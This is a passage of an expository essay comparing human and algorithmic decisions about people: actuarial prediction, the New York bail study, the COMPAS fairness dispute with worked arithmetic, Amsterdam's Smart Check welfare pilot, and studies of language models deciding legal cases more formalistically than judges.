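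The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, such as the subject or the experts' profession. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information plus some of their own, and the formula never had more than the experts. Experience and training made little difference to how well the experts did.

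The 64 ties can support either side. Grove and Meehl would count them in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper. But someone who thinks people are owed a human decision could point out that humans were about as accurate as the formula in those studies.

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them miss their court dates. If forecasters have only the record, and their score is an average over all 100 defendants, the best estimate for each defendant is 30%. An expert who says 10% for some and 60% for others will score worse unless those differences reflect something the record leaves out. Once people agree to score predictions by averages, a method built on averages is very hard to beat. The evidence still has value, because nobody could have known in advance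 that interviewing every student would add so little.

Recht's argument also depends on the future resembling the past. Populations change, so a formula that nobody updates becomes less accurate. He notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they stop working well within years.

### The unique person and the broken leg

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport rejected the use of group rates to predict what one person will do. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because he either will or won't. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. The prisoner is unique and will play only once, but he would be foolish not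 to care which revolver he picked. They concede that it can be hard to say which group's rate applies to someone. A man may belong to one group in which 80% offend again and to another in which 30% do.

Meehl himself raised a better objection. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he'll stay at home, while a formula with no entry for broken legs will still give a 90% chance that he goes. People can recognise that a fact is decisive even if the formula's designers never thought of it.

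Meehl accepted this but wanted a record of how often people were right when they claimed to have spotted an exception. Say a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and gets 80 right, and an official reverses ten of them. Each correct reversal removes a mistake and each wrong one adds one, so the official has to be right about at least six of the ten to improve on the formula. Someone who picked the ten cases at random would be right about only two on average. The official therefore has to be good at telling real exceptions from facts that are merely striking.

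A language model that reads the whole file might notice the leg too, provided that somebody had written it down.

### The New York bail study

The most influential recent comparison of human and machine judgment used records of real cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained software on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released, using only information the judges also had. Bail decisions suited the comparison because they are supposed to depend only on the risk of misconduct, chiefly failing to return to court.

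Comparing algorithms with judges is difficult because court records show whether released defendants missed their court dates, but not whether jailed defendants would have. If an algorithm would have released a man the judge jailed, nobody can check whether it was right. Assuming that he would have behaved like released men with the same record could make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. The judge may have jailed him for something the record leaves out, such as a threat he made at the hearing, which would make him riskier than he looks on paper.

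Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this problem by using differences between judges.

1. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.
2. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the record shows how those people behaved.
3. The algorithm ranks the defendants whom the lenient judges released, and jails the riskiest of them on paper until its release rate matches that of the strict judges.
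4. The researchers then compare the misconduct of those still free on paper with the misconduct of those whom the strict judges released.

In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 miss court. The algorithm chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If seven of those ten were among the 18, only 11 of the remaining 80 miss court, four fewer than under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 90 are known because the lenient judge released them.

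The comparison can't cover the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about such defendants. Judges might also have had aims that the algorithm ignored, such as letting people keep their jobs, and some of their apparent mistakes might have been deliberate. The algorithm's advantage remained after the researchers allowed for several such aims.

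In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime also fell. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities, but whether a machine's mistakes fall equally on different groups is a separate question.

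The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jailed low-risk people who faced a serious one. Stricter judges jailed extra people from the whole range of predicted risk, including some with fairly low predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants.

### What later studies found

Later results are less favourable to machines, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data using weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, 2024). Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges make such mistakes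 was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let it decide every case depended on how much jailing one thinks a given reduction in misconduct is worth.

Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that judges in one court made fewer mistakes on their own than they would have by following the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts calculate from nine facts about a defendant. Defendants would have been worse off if the score had decided. It had a higher false positive rate than the judges, meaning that it recommended harsher bail terms for a larger share of the people who would not have reoffended.

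Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Whether that counts as better judging depends on how one weighs a year in prison against a crime. The estimate is less secure than the New York one because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

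These studies tested different kinds of machine. The New York algorithm was a research model that combined many decision trees, while the Public Safety Assessment is a short points system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A research model's success is therefore weak evidence about the scores courts use. It is also unclear whether courts would gain much by switching to machine learning, since studies disagree about whether it predicts crime better than the older formulas.

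The scores in use are not very accurate in absolute terms either, so a score could beat the average judge and still be wrong about many people. Given one defendant who went on to commit misconduct and one who didn't, six American pretrial tools ranked the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, according to studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. A useless score would do so half the time, and a perfect score always would.

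Some judges do seem to notice real exceptions to an algorithm's predictions. In a study of 62 bail judges described in the review, a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making good use of facts it didn't have, such as the aggravating circumstances of an offence. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

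### Lay people against a commercial score

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have used for more than a million defendants. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked them to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The participants had no legal training, but their pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, against about 65% for COMPAS. *Psychological AI*, an article in favour of simpler algorithms, treats results like this as evidence against COMPAS, which uses more than 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers.

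Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. But algorithms were more accurate than people on all three of the other datasets the researchers tried, and also when both had more detailed information about each defendant. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right.

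That feedback had made the original task unusually easy to learn. A bail judge may wait months to find out whether a released defendant came back, and never finds out whether a jailed one would have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think that Dressel and Farid's participants probably did well because of the experiment's design. They add that participants in such experiments see only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge also has police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court to consider. Some of that material distracts judges, but some may reveal an unusual fact that should change the prediction, so it's hard to say how much the experiments overstate or understate real judges' accuracy.

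The replies are a stronger defense of algorithms in general than of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using just two facts, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. *Psychological AI* proposes a formula too, one that uses a few useful facts and rounds their weights, giving up some precision in the hope of predicting better. Neither formula is good evidence for leaving the prediction to people.

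### Consistent and scattered judges

Even when a formula uses no more information than people have, it has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts. Human judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random.

A small example shows how much noise can matter. Suppose 30% of defendants with a certain record miss court. Four judges look at this record and put the risk at 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30%, so as a group they have no bias. A program always estimates 40%, which is ten points too high.

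The usual way to compare them is mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between the estimates and the truth. Each judge's error has two parts: the distance from the judge's estimate to the group's average, and the distance from that average to the truth. When one squares the errors and averages them, the terms that mix the two parts cancel out, because the judges' distances from their own average add up to zero. What remains is:

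mean squared error = bias² + variance

| | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Always 40% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Four judges | 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The program is never right, but it does better than the judges because its bias is small. If its answer were always 50%, its error would be 400 and the judges would do better.

However, a lower error doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a court jails anyone whose risk is above 35%. These defendants' true risk is 30%, so they should all go free. The program overestimates their risk and jails all of them, while the judges jail only half. If the limit is 45% instead, the program correctly releases everyone, but one judge in four still jails them. A consistent bias does the most harm when it pushes the estimates for a whole group of people above the limit.

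A court could also reduce noise without a program. If all four judges looked at each case and the court averaged their estimates, the result would be 30% every time, but this would take four times as many judges' hours.

The bail study suggests that noise accounts for some of the New York judges' mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. Releasing people according to this model's predictions led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. The model reproduced the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but left out much of what made them treat similar cases differently.

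Noise in human decisions can also be useful for building a machine. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of hiring, argues that machine learning can help most where human decisions are both biased and noisy. If managers always rejected applicants without a degree, the company's records couldn't show whether such people did the job well. If some managers hired them anyway, software can learn from the results. According to the study, learning from those results should reduce bias but seldom eliminate it.

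The bail researchers could check their algorithm only because judges also disagreed about whom to release. If every court followed one program without exception, that evidence would disappear. Courts would then have to release some people against the program's advice to find out whether it was still right.

### Decisions without an answer key

All these comparisons need an outcome that someone can check afterwards, and the available outcomes are imperfect. The police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where they patrol, so a formula that predicts rearrest well may be predicting police activity as well as crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, because courts record those regardless of what the police do.

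Many consequential decisions have no such outcome, so Moor's fuzzy standards apply to them. An asylum judge must decide whether a woman's account of persecution is credible. If he refuses her claim, he will probably never hear what happened to her, and even if she comes to no harm after returning home, that doesn't show she lied or that her fear was unreasonable. A family court that gives custody to a father can see how the child gets on with him, but not how the child would have done with the mother. Even if it could see both lives, it would still have to decide whether a calmer home matters more than staying close to a sister.

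Sentencing involves predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, but that prediction isn't enough to decide the sentence. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a burglar's youth raises his risk score. Many judges also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. For those judges, the burglar's youth is a reason for both a longer sentence and a shorter one. Even a formula that accurately predicts whether he will burgle another house can't determine how much weight the judge should give to risk and to blame.

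## Can a machine's decisions about people be fair?

A risk score can predict better than the average judge and still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that untrained people roughly matched in accuracy. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a given score meant the same risk for black and white defendants. Each side used a reasonable definition of fairness and had figures to support its claim, but a score can rarely satisfy both definitions.

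### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used public records to find out what happened to people scored before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They counted a medium or high score as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives the results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

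| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, COMPAS had flagged black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black defendants.

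Northpointe cited the last row. About six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race, so a judge could read a flag the same way for everyone. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the accusation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its sample. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and also lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended. But it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

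### Why a score can't satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sides' measures constrain each other. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires PPV to be the same in every group. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group. In any group, these quantities obey the equation:

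false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

One can derive this by counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags p(1−FNR)N of them. These people make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them the score also flags (1−PPV)/PPV people who don't reoffend. Multiplying p(1−FNR)N by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

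Suppose a score is used to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it fails to flag 40% of those who do. Half of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Other people flagged | 20 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
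| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

In both groups, people flagged by the score have a 60% risk of reoffending, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

A court could make the false positive rates equal only by making something else unequal. It could flag 28 of the 70 harmless people in group B instead of 12. Both rates would then be 40%, but only 18 of the 46 people flagged in group B would reoffend, so a flag there would mean a 39% risk. Or it could raise the bar for group A until only 17% of its harmless members were flagged. If a flag still had to mean a 60% risk, the court would flag only about 13 of group A's 50 reoffenders. The conflict disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the score never flags anyone wrongly.

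The same arithmetic explains much of what ProPublica found. If COMPAS had matched its overall positive predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both races, its false positive rate would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

This also applies to human judges, because the equation holds for any decision that sorts people into two categories, such as jailed and released. If a judge is right equally often about the people she jails from each group, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, she will still jail a larger share of the harmless people in the group that reoffends more. The pattern is harder to see with a judge because nobody learns what the people she jailed would have done if released.

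### Choosing a measure

Mathematics can show that the standards conflict but not which one a court should give up. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, because otherwise it will mislead her about one group. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being wrongly flagged.

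How much the false positive rate matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. Among people who wouldn't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the sentences were three years and one year, the Broward figures would mean that black defendants who wouldn't reoffend got about five more months in prison, on average, than white defendants who wouldn't reoffend.

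But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help with staying out of trouble. A high score may then be a benefit, and the people with the strongest complaint would be those who needed help but didn't get a high score. In Broward County, they would be the white reoffenders whom COMPAS rated as low risk.

Removing a sensitive fact, such as a person's sex, from a score doesn't settle whether the score is fair. Among people with high COMPAS scores, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women, so the same score overstated a woman's risk compared with a man's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The county would have had to treat men and women differently to make a score mean the same for both, and some people would consider that unfair too.

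### Auditing a machine

Suppose a manager turns down a woman for a job and says that another candidate had more experience. She may suspect that he would have hired a man with her record. She can't make him decide again without knowing her sex, and he may not know himself whether it affected his decision.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that software makes discrimination easier to prove. The group includes three of the New York bail researchers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Investigators can check what the designers told the software to predict and what data they trained it on. They can also rerun it on the same application with one fact changed. If they find a fault, the company can correct it for every future applicant at once, whereas retraining hundreds of managers takes much longer and may not work. The same group's 2020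 paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, grants that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination as people use them today.

The simple test of changing one sensitive fact doesn't work if the software never receives that fact. Even if an auditor can change "woman" to "man" on a loan application, the application still shows the five years of part-time work the applicant did while her children were small. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a method that tries to deal with this by using estimates of which facts cause which others. The method requires the outcome to stay the same when someone's background is switched, for example from non-Western to Western. The auditor still has to decide which differences count as effects of the person's background, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

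An audit also needs access. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that keeping the necessary data is expensive and that companies will resist revealing how their products work, so the law may have to force them. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe disputed ProPublica's findings but declined to share its calculations. The defendant in State v. Loomis challenged that secrecy in court and lost. ProPublica could check the scores because Florida has strong open-records laws. Its analysis revealed the unequal error rates but could not show how COMPAS arrived at any particular score.

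In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (2026), Elie Mystal, who covers justice for The Nation, doubts that AI will make American courts fairer. He thinks private companies will build AI judges for profit, keep their workings secret and adjust them whenever powerful people dislike the results. Anyone can read a judge's opinion and appeal against its reasoning, he says, but a defendant can't do that with a proprietary score. As far as he knows, no government body has published a study of COMPAS's accuracy and bias, so he had to rely on ProPublica's figures from ten years earlier. He quotes one of them out of context, the finding that black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for criminal record and other differences. That figure was for violent crime, and the figure for reoffending in general was 45%.

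Mystal also says that nobody can program AI to be fair, since humans "don't even agree on what 'fair' is". The COMPAS dispute supports his point that people disagree. But human judges also have to choose between standards of fairness, and they usually do so without noticing. A court that buys software can state its choice openly and let people object.

His complaint about secrecy is stronger, and it contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues less than it may seem to. They say that algorithms could be a force for equity with the right safeguards, and he sees no sign that anyone with power will insist on those safeguards. He points out that Congress has passed no law on the use of AI in courts and may not have the constitutional power to tell judges how to use it. If he is right about the politics, courts will seldom use the kind of software that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

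Mystal has little faith in human judges either, and calls the decision a choice between evils. He cites a 2025 study in which every group preferred judges who relied on their own expertise, but black participants gave judges who consulted AI higher fairness ratings than white and Hispanic participants did. He says he understands why black participants did so, given what he knows of white judges.

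### Bias in the records

Mystal's other main charge is that software trained on a racist system's records will repeat its racism. This is a problem for audits too, because auditors often have to use the same records.

Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders there, but only half of those in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. Software trained on these records will rate people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as riskier. An auditor with the same records may find that a flag means the same chance of arrest in both places, and conclude that the software meets Northpointe's standard. All the rates in the COMPAS table depend on knowing who reoffended, so the auditor can't use them to detect that the police missed more crime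 in one place than in the other.

A judge who has spent years reading arrest records may have picked up the same false impression as the software. Neither can correct it without better evidence. A welfare office can get such evidence more easily than a court, because it can check a random sample of claims, including ones nobody finds suspicious. This shows how often each group actually makes mistakes, but it means bothering some people who have done nothing to attract attention.

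### The same mistake everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman object to something that a fair error rate doesn't prevent, but they concede that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he has no duty to applicants to pursue his own interests sensibly, and the people he rejects can apply elsewhere. Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, even when it serves the employer's interests.

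Creel and Hellman think this changes when many employers use the same tool, because the applicant will face the same shoelace rule at each of them. They cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the hundred largest American companies used one firm, HireVue, to screen candidates.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified person is about one in ten million (0.2 to the tenth power). If all ten use one program that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%, so one qualified person in five can't get a job with any of them. Yet each employer's error rate is the same as before, and it may be equal for men and women and for every race.

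Buying from different companies may not be enough to prevent this, because programs that learn from the same data can pick up the same accidental patterns. If the few graduates of some college in a shared set of hiring data happened to be bad employees, several competing products might all learn to reject that college's graduates. Good data are often scarce, so companies may end up using the same data. Creel and Hellman give the example of medical software, where most training data on American patients came from California, Massachusetts and New York.

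Different people can also make the same mistake, even without software. When most employers in a town refused to hire black workers, a black applicant was rejected by one after another. The argument against relying on one program is therefore strongest where people's errors differ. Someone facing a prejudice that most managers share might have a better chance with one program that a regulator can inspect and correct than with ten managers.

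Creel and Hellman suggest limiting how much of a market one company's algorithms can control, and adding some randomness to the decisions. An employer might, for example, choose a few interviewees by lottery from applicants just below the cut-off. Some of them would get a chance the program would have denied them, and the employer would learn how such people do in the job. The drawback is that this would bring back some of the noise that counted against human judges.

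A welfare office has no competitors, so a claimant can't take a rejected claim elsewhere. She may still get a different caseworker the next time she applies, but not if the office has replaced its caseworkers with one program.

### Amsterdam's attempt

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, which it let journalists examine. The Netherlands had reason to be careful, because the national government had resigned in 2021 after officials, guided partly by an algorithm's risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud.

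Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their sex, age or nationality. It gave each applicant a score, and those who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

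The first version was biased anyway. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the story, compared that version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged, among people who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% | Non-Dutch |
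| Share who needed no investigation, among people flagged | 40% | 33% | Dutch |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases of people with non-Western nationality counted for less if the investigation had been justified and for more if it hadn't, and the city did the reverse for people with Western nationality. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the groups. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

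The repair made the model less fair in other ways, as one would expect from the arithmetic. The share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already wrongly flagged parents caring for children full-time more often than other people, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts. An auditor can check any group someone thinks of, but as groups are defined more narrowly, their number grows quickly and each contains fewer people.

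The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked the model's conclusions. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The original version had been biased against non-Dutch applicants and men, but the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

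Lighthouse Reports traces the excess flags to the training data. More than half of the past cases in the data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the model overestimated how many applications would contain errors. Raising the cut-off score would have reduced the excess. The reversal is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since 1,600 applications leave few wrongly flagged people in each group, or new applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways the tests couldn't account for. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on algorithmic fairness, similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened.

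The project's managers wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

Stopping the Smart Check pilot didn't end the bias. Caseworkers went back to doing the first check, though the city's own comparison test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the pilot, noted that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on caseworker bias but had postponed it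 several times by the time the journalists published.

The city had good reason to stop, because the model was failing at its main task as well as at fairness. If the model had found more errors with fewer investigations, Chen's question would have been much harder to answer. The case also supports the argument for auditing, since the city discovered the caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with.

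Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had opposed the project from the start. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that the old process also discriminated, and said the council had always pointed this out. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. That software would also make mistakes, perhaps unequal ones, but a person it wrongly picked out would get a letter offering help instead of a visit from an investigator.

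### Language models and trust

Smart Check used 15 known facts, so auditors could examine the effect of each one, but a language model can react to anything in a file, including an applicant's name or writing style. In a study published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in April 2026, Hebrew University researchers examined how much such models' trust in a person depended on signs that the person was trustworthy, and how much on demographic facts.

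The models' trust mostly followed patterns similar to people's. But different models judged people differently, and in some cases neither trustworthiness nor demographic facts predicted a model's trust very well. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*, the models imitated the structure of human judgment more rigidly and with less nuance, and their biases may be harder to detect. Dover, one of the researchers, said people shouldn't assume these systems "see people the way we do".

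The study tested trust in an experiment, not decisions on real claims, so it doesn't show how often a language model would treat a real applicant unfairly. Its results still matter for anyone planning an audit. If a lender's model distrusts people of a certain religion, the lender can detect this by changing the religion in a thousand old applications and running them again. If the model's trust depends on neither trustworthiness nor demographic facts, the same test will find no bias against any group, even though applicants are gaining or losing loans for reasons unrelated to whether they will repay. To find those reasons, the lender would have to vary many other details, such as the length of a letter or the order of the facts, and might never think of the one that matters.

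## How do language models decide cases that human judges have decided?

Researchers have begun giving language models cases that human judges had already decided, many of which the judges had decided in experiments. When the law was fairly clear, the models followed it more closely than the judges did. This does not necessarily make the models better judges, because the human judges may have had good reasons for departing from the law.

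### A war-crimes appeal

The first comparison reused an older experiment on human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs concerned one fairly simple point of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which differed in whether a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers made the defendant look sympathetic.

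The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With about 16 judges for each defendant, that is a difference of about seven judges. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character.

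Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It did the opposite of the judges, following the precedent and ignoring the defendant's character. Law students in the experiment had done much the same. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule without weighing sympathy or the justice of the particular case.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. One prompt asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary infers that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.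 Failed prompts can't show that, because further training might change how a model weighs such facts.

Spamann and Klöhn themselves describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't clearly wrong. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the real case or the published experiment.

### A car accident and two states' laws

A later experiment had a clearer legal answer, at least in half of its versions. For *Law Matters* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented car accident case. The judges first had to work out which state's law applied, because the accident happened in Kansas and the people involved lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The choice mattered because the law seemed to limit the damages in only some versions.

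Some judges had to decide as a Wyoming court would, by applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to decide as a South Dakota court would, by asking which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case. The first approach is a rule, and the second is a standard that gives the judge more discretion. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic.

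Klerman and Spamann report that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule and less than half the time under the South Dakota standard. This time, sympathy had no detectable effect. Many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit, and those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead.

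In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. They put the judges' overall rate at 52%. Posner told an audience in April 2026 that the models had made no mistakes, while some of the judges had got facts or law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The 52% figure depends on the South Dakota standard having one right answer. Legislators and courts often choose a standard because they want judges to use their own judgment, so a judge who reached an unusual result in South Dakota may have made a smaller mistake than one who ignored Wyoming's rule. But almost a quarter of the judges' decisions in Wyoming departed from a simple rule, while none of GPT-5's did.

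### Law or justice, but not both

An official deciding the case of the woman with the unopened letters has to respect the rule on missed interviews, but also ask whether applying it to her would be unjust. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how language models handle this tension. In six experiments with short written cases, they collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

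The human participants balanced law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. GPT-4o's behaviour in the war-crimes appeal therefore wasn't peculiar to that case or to one company's model.

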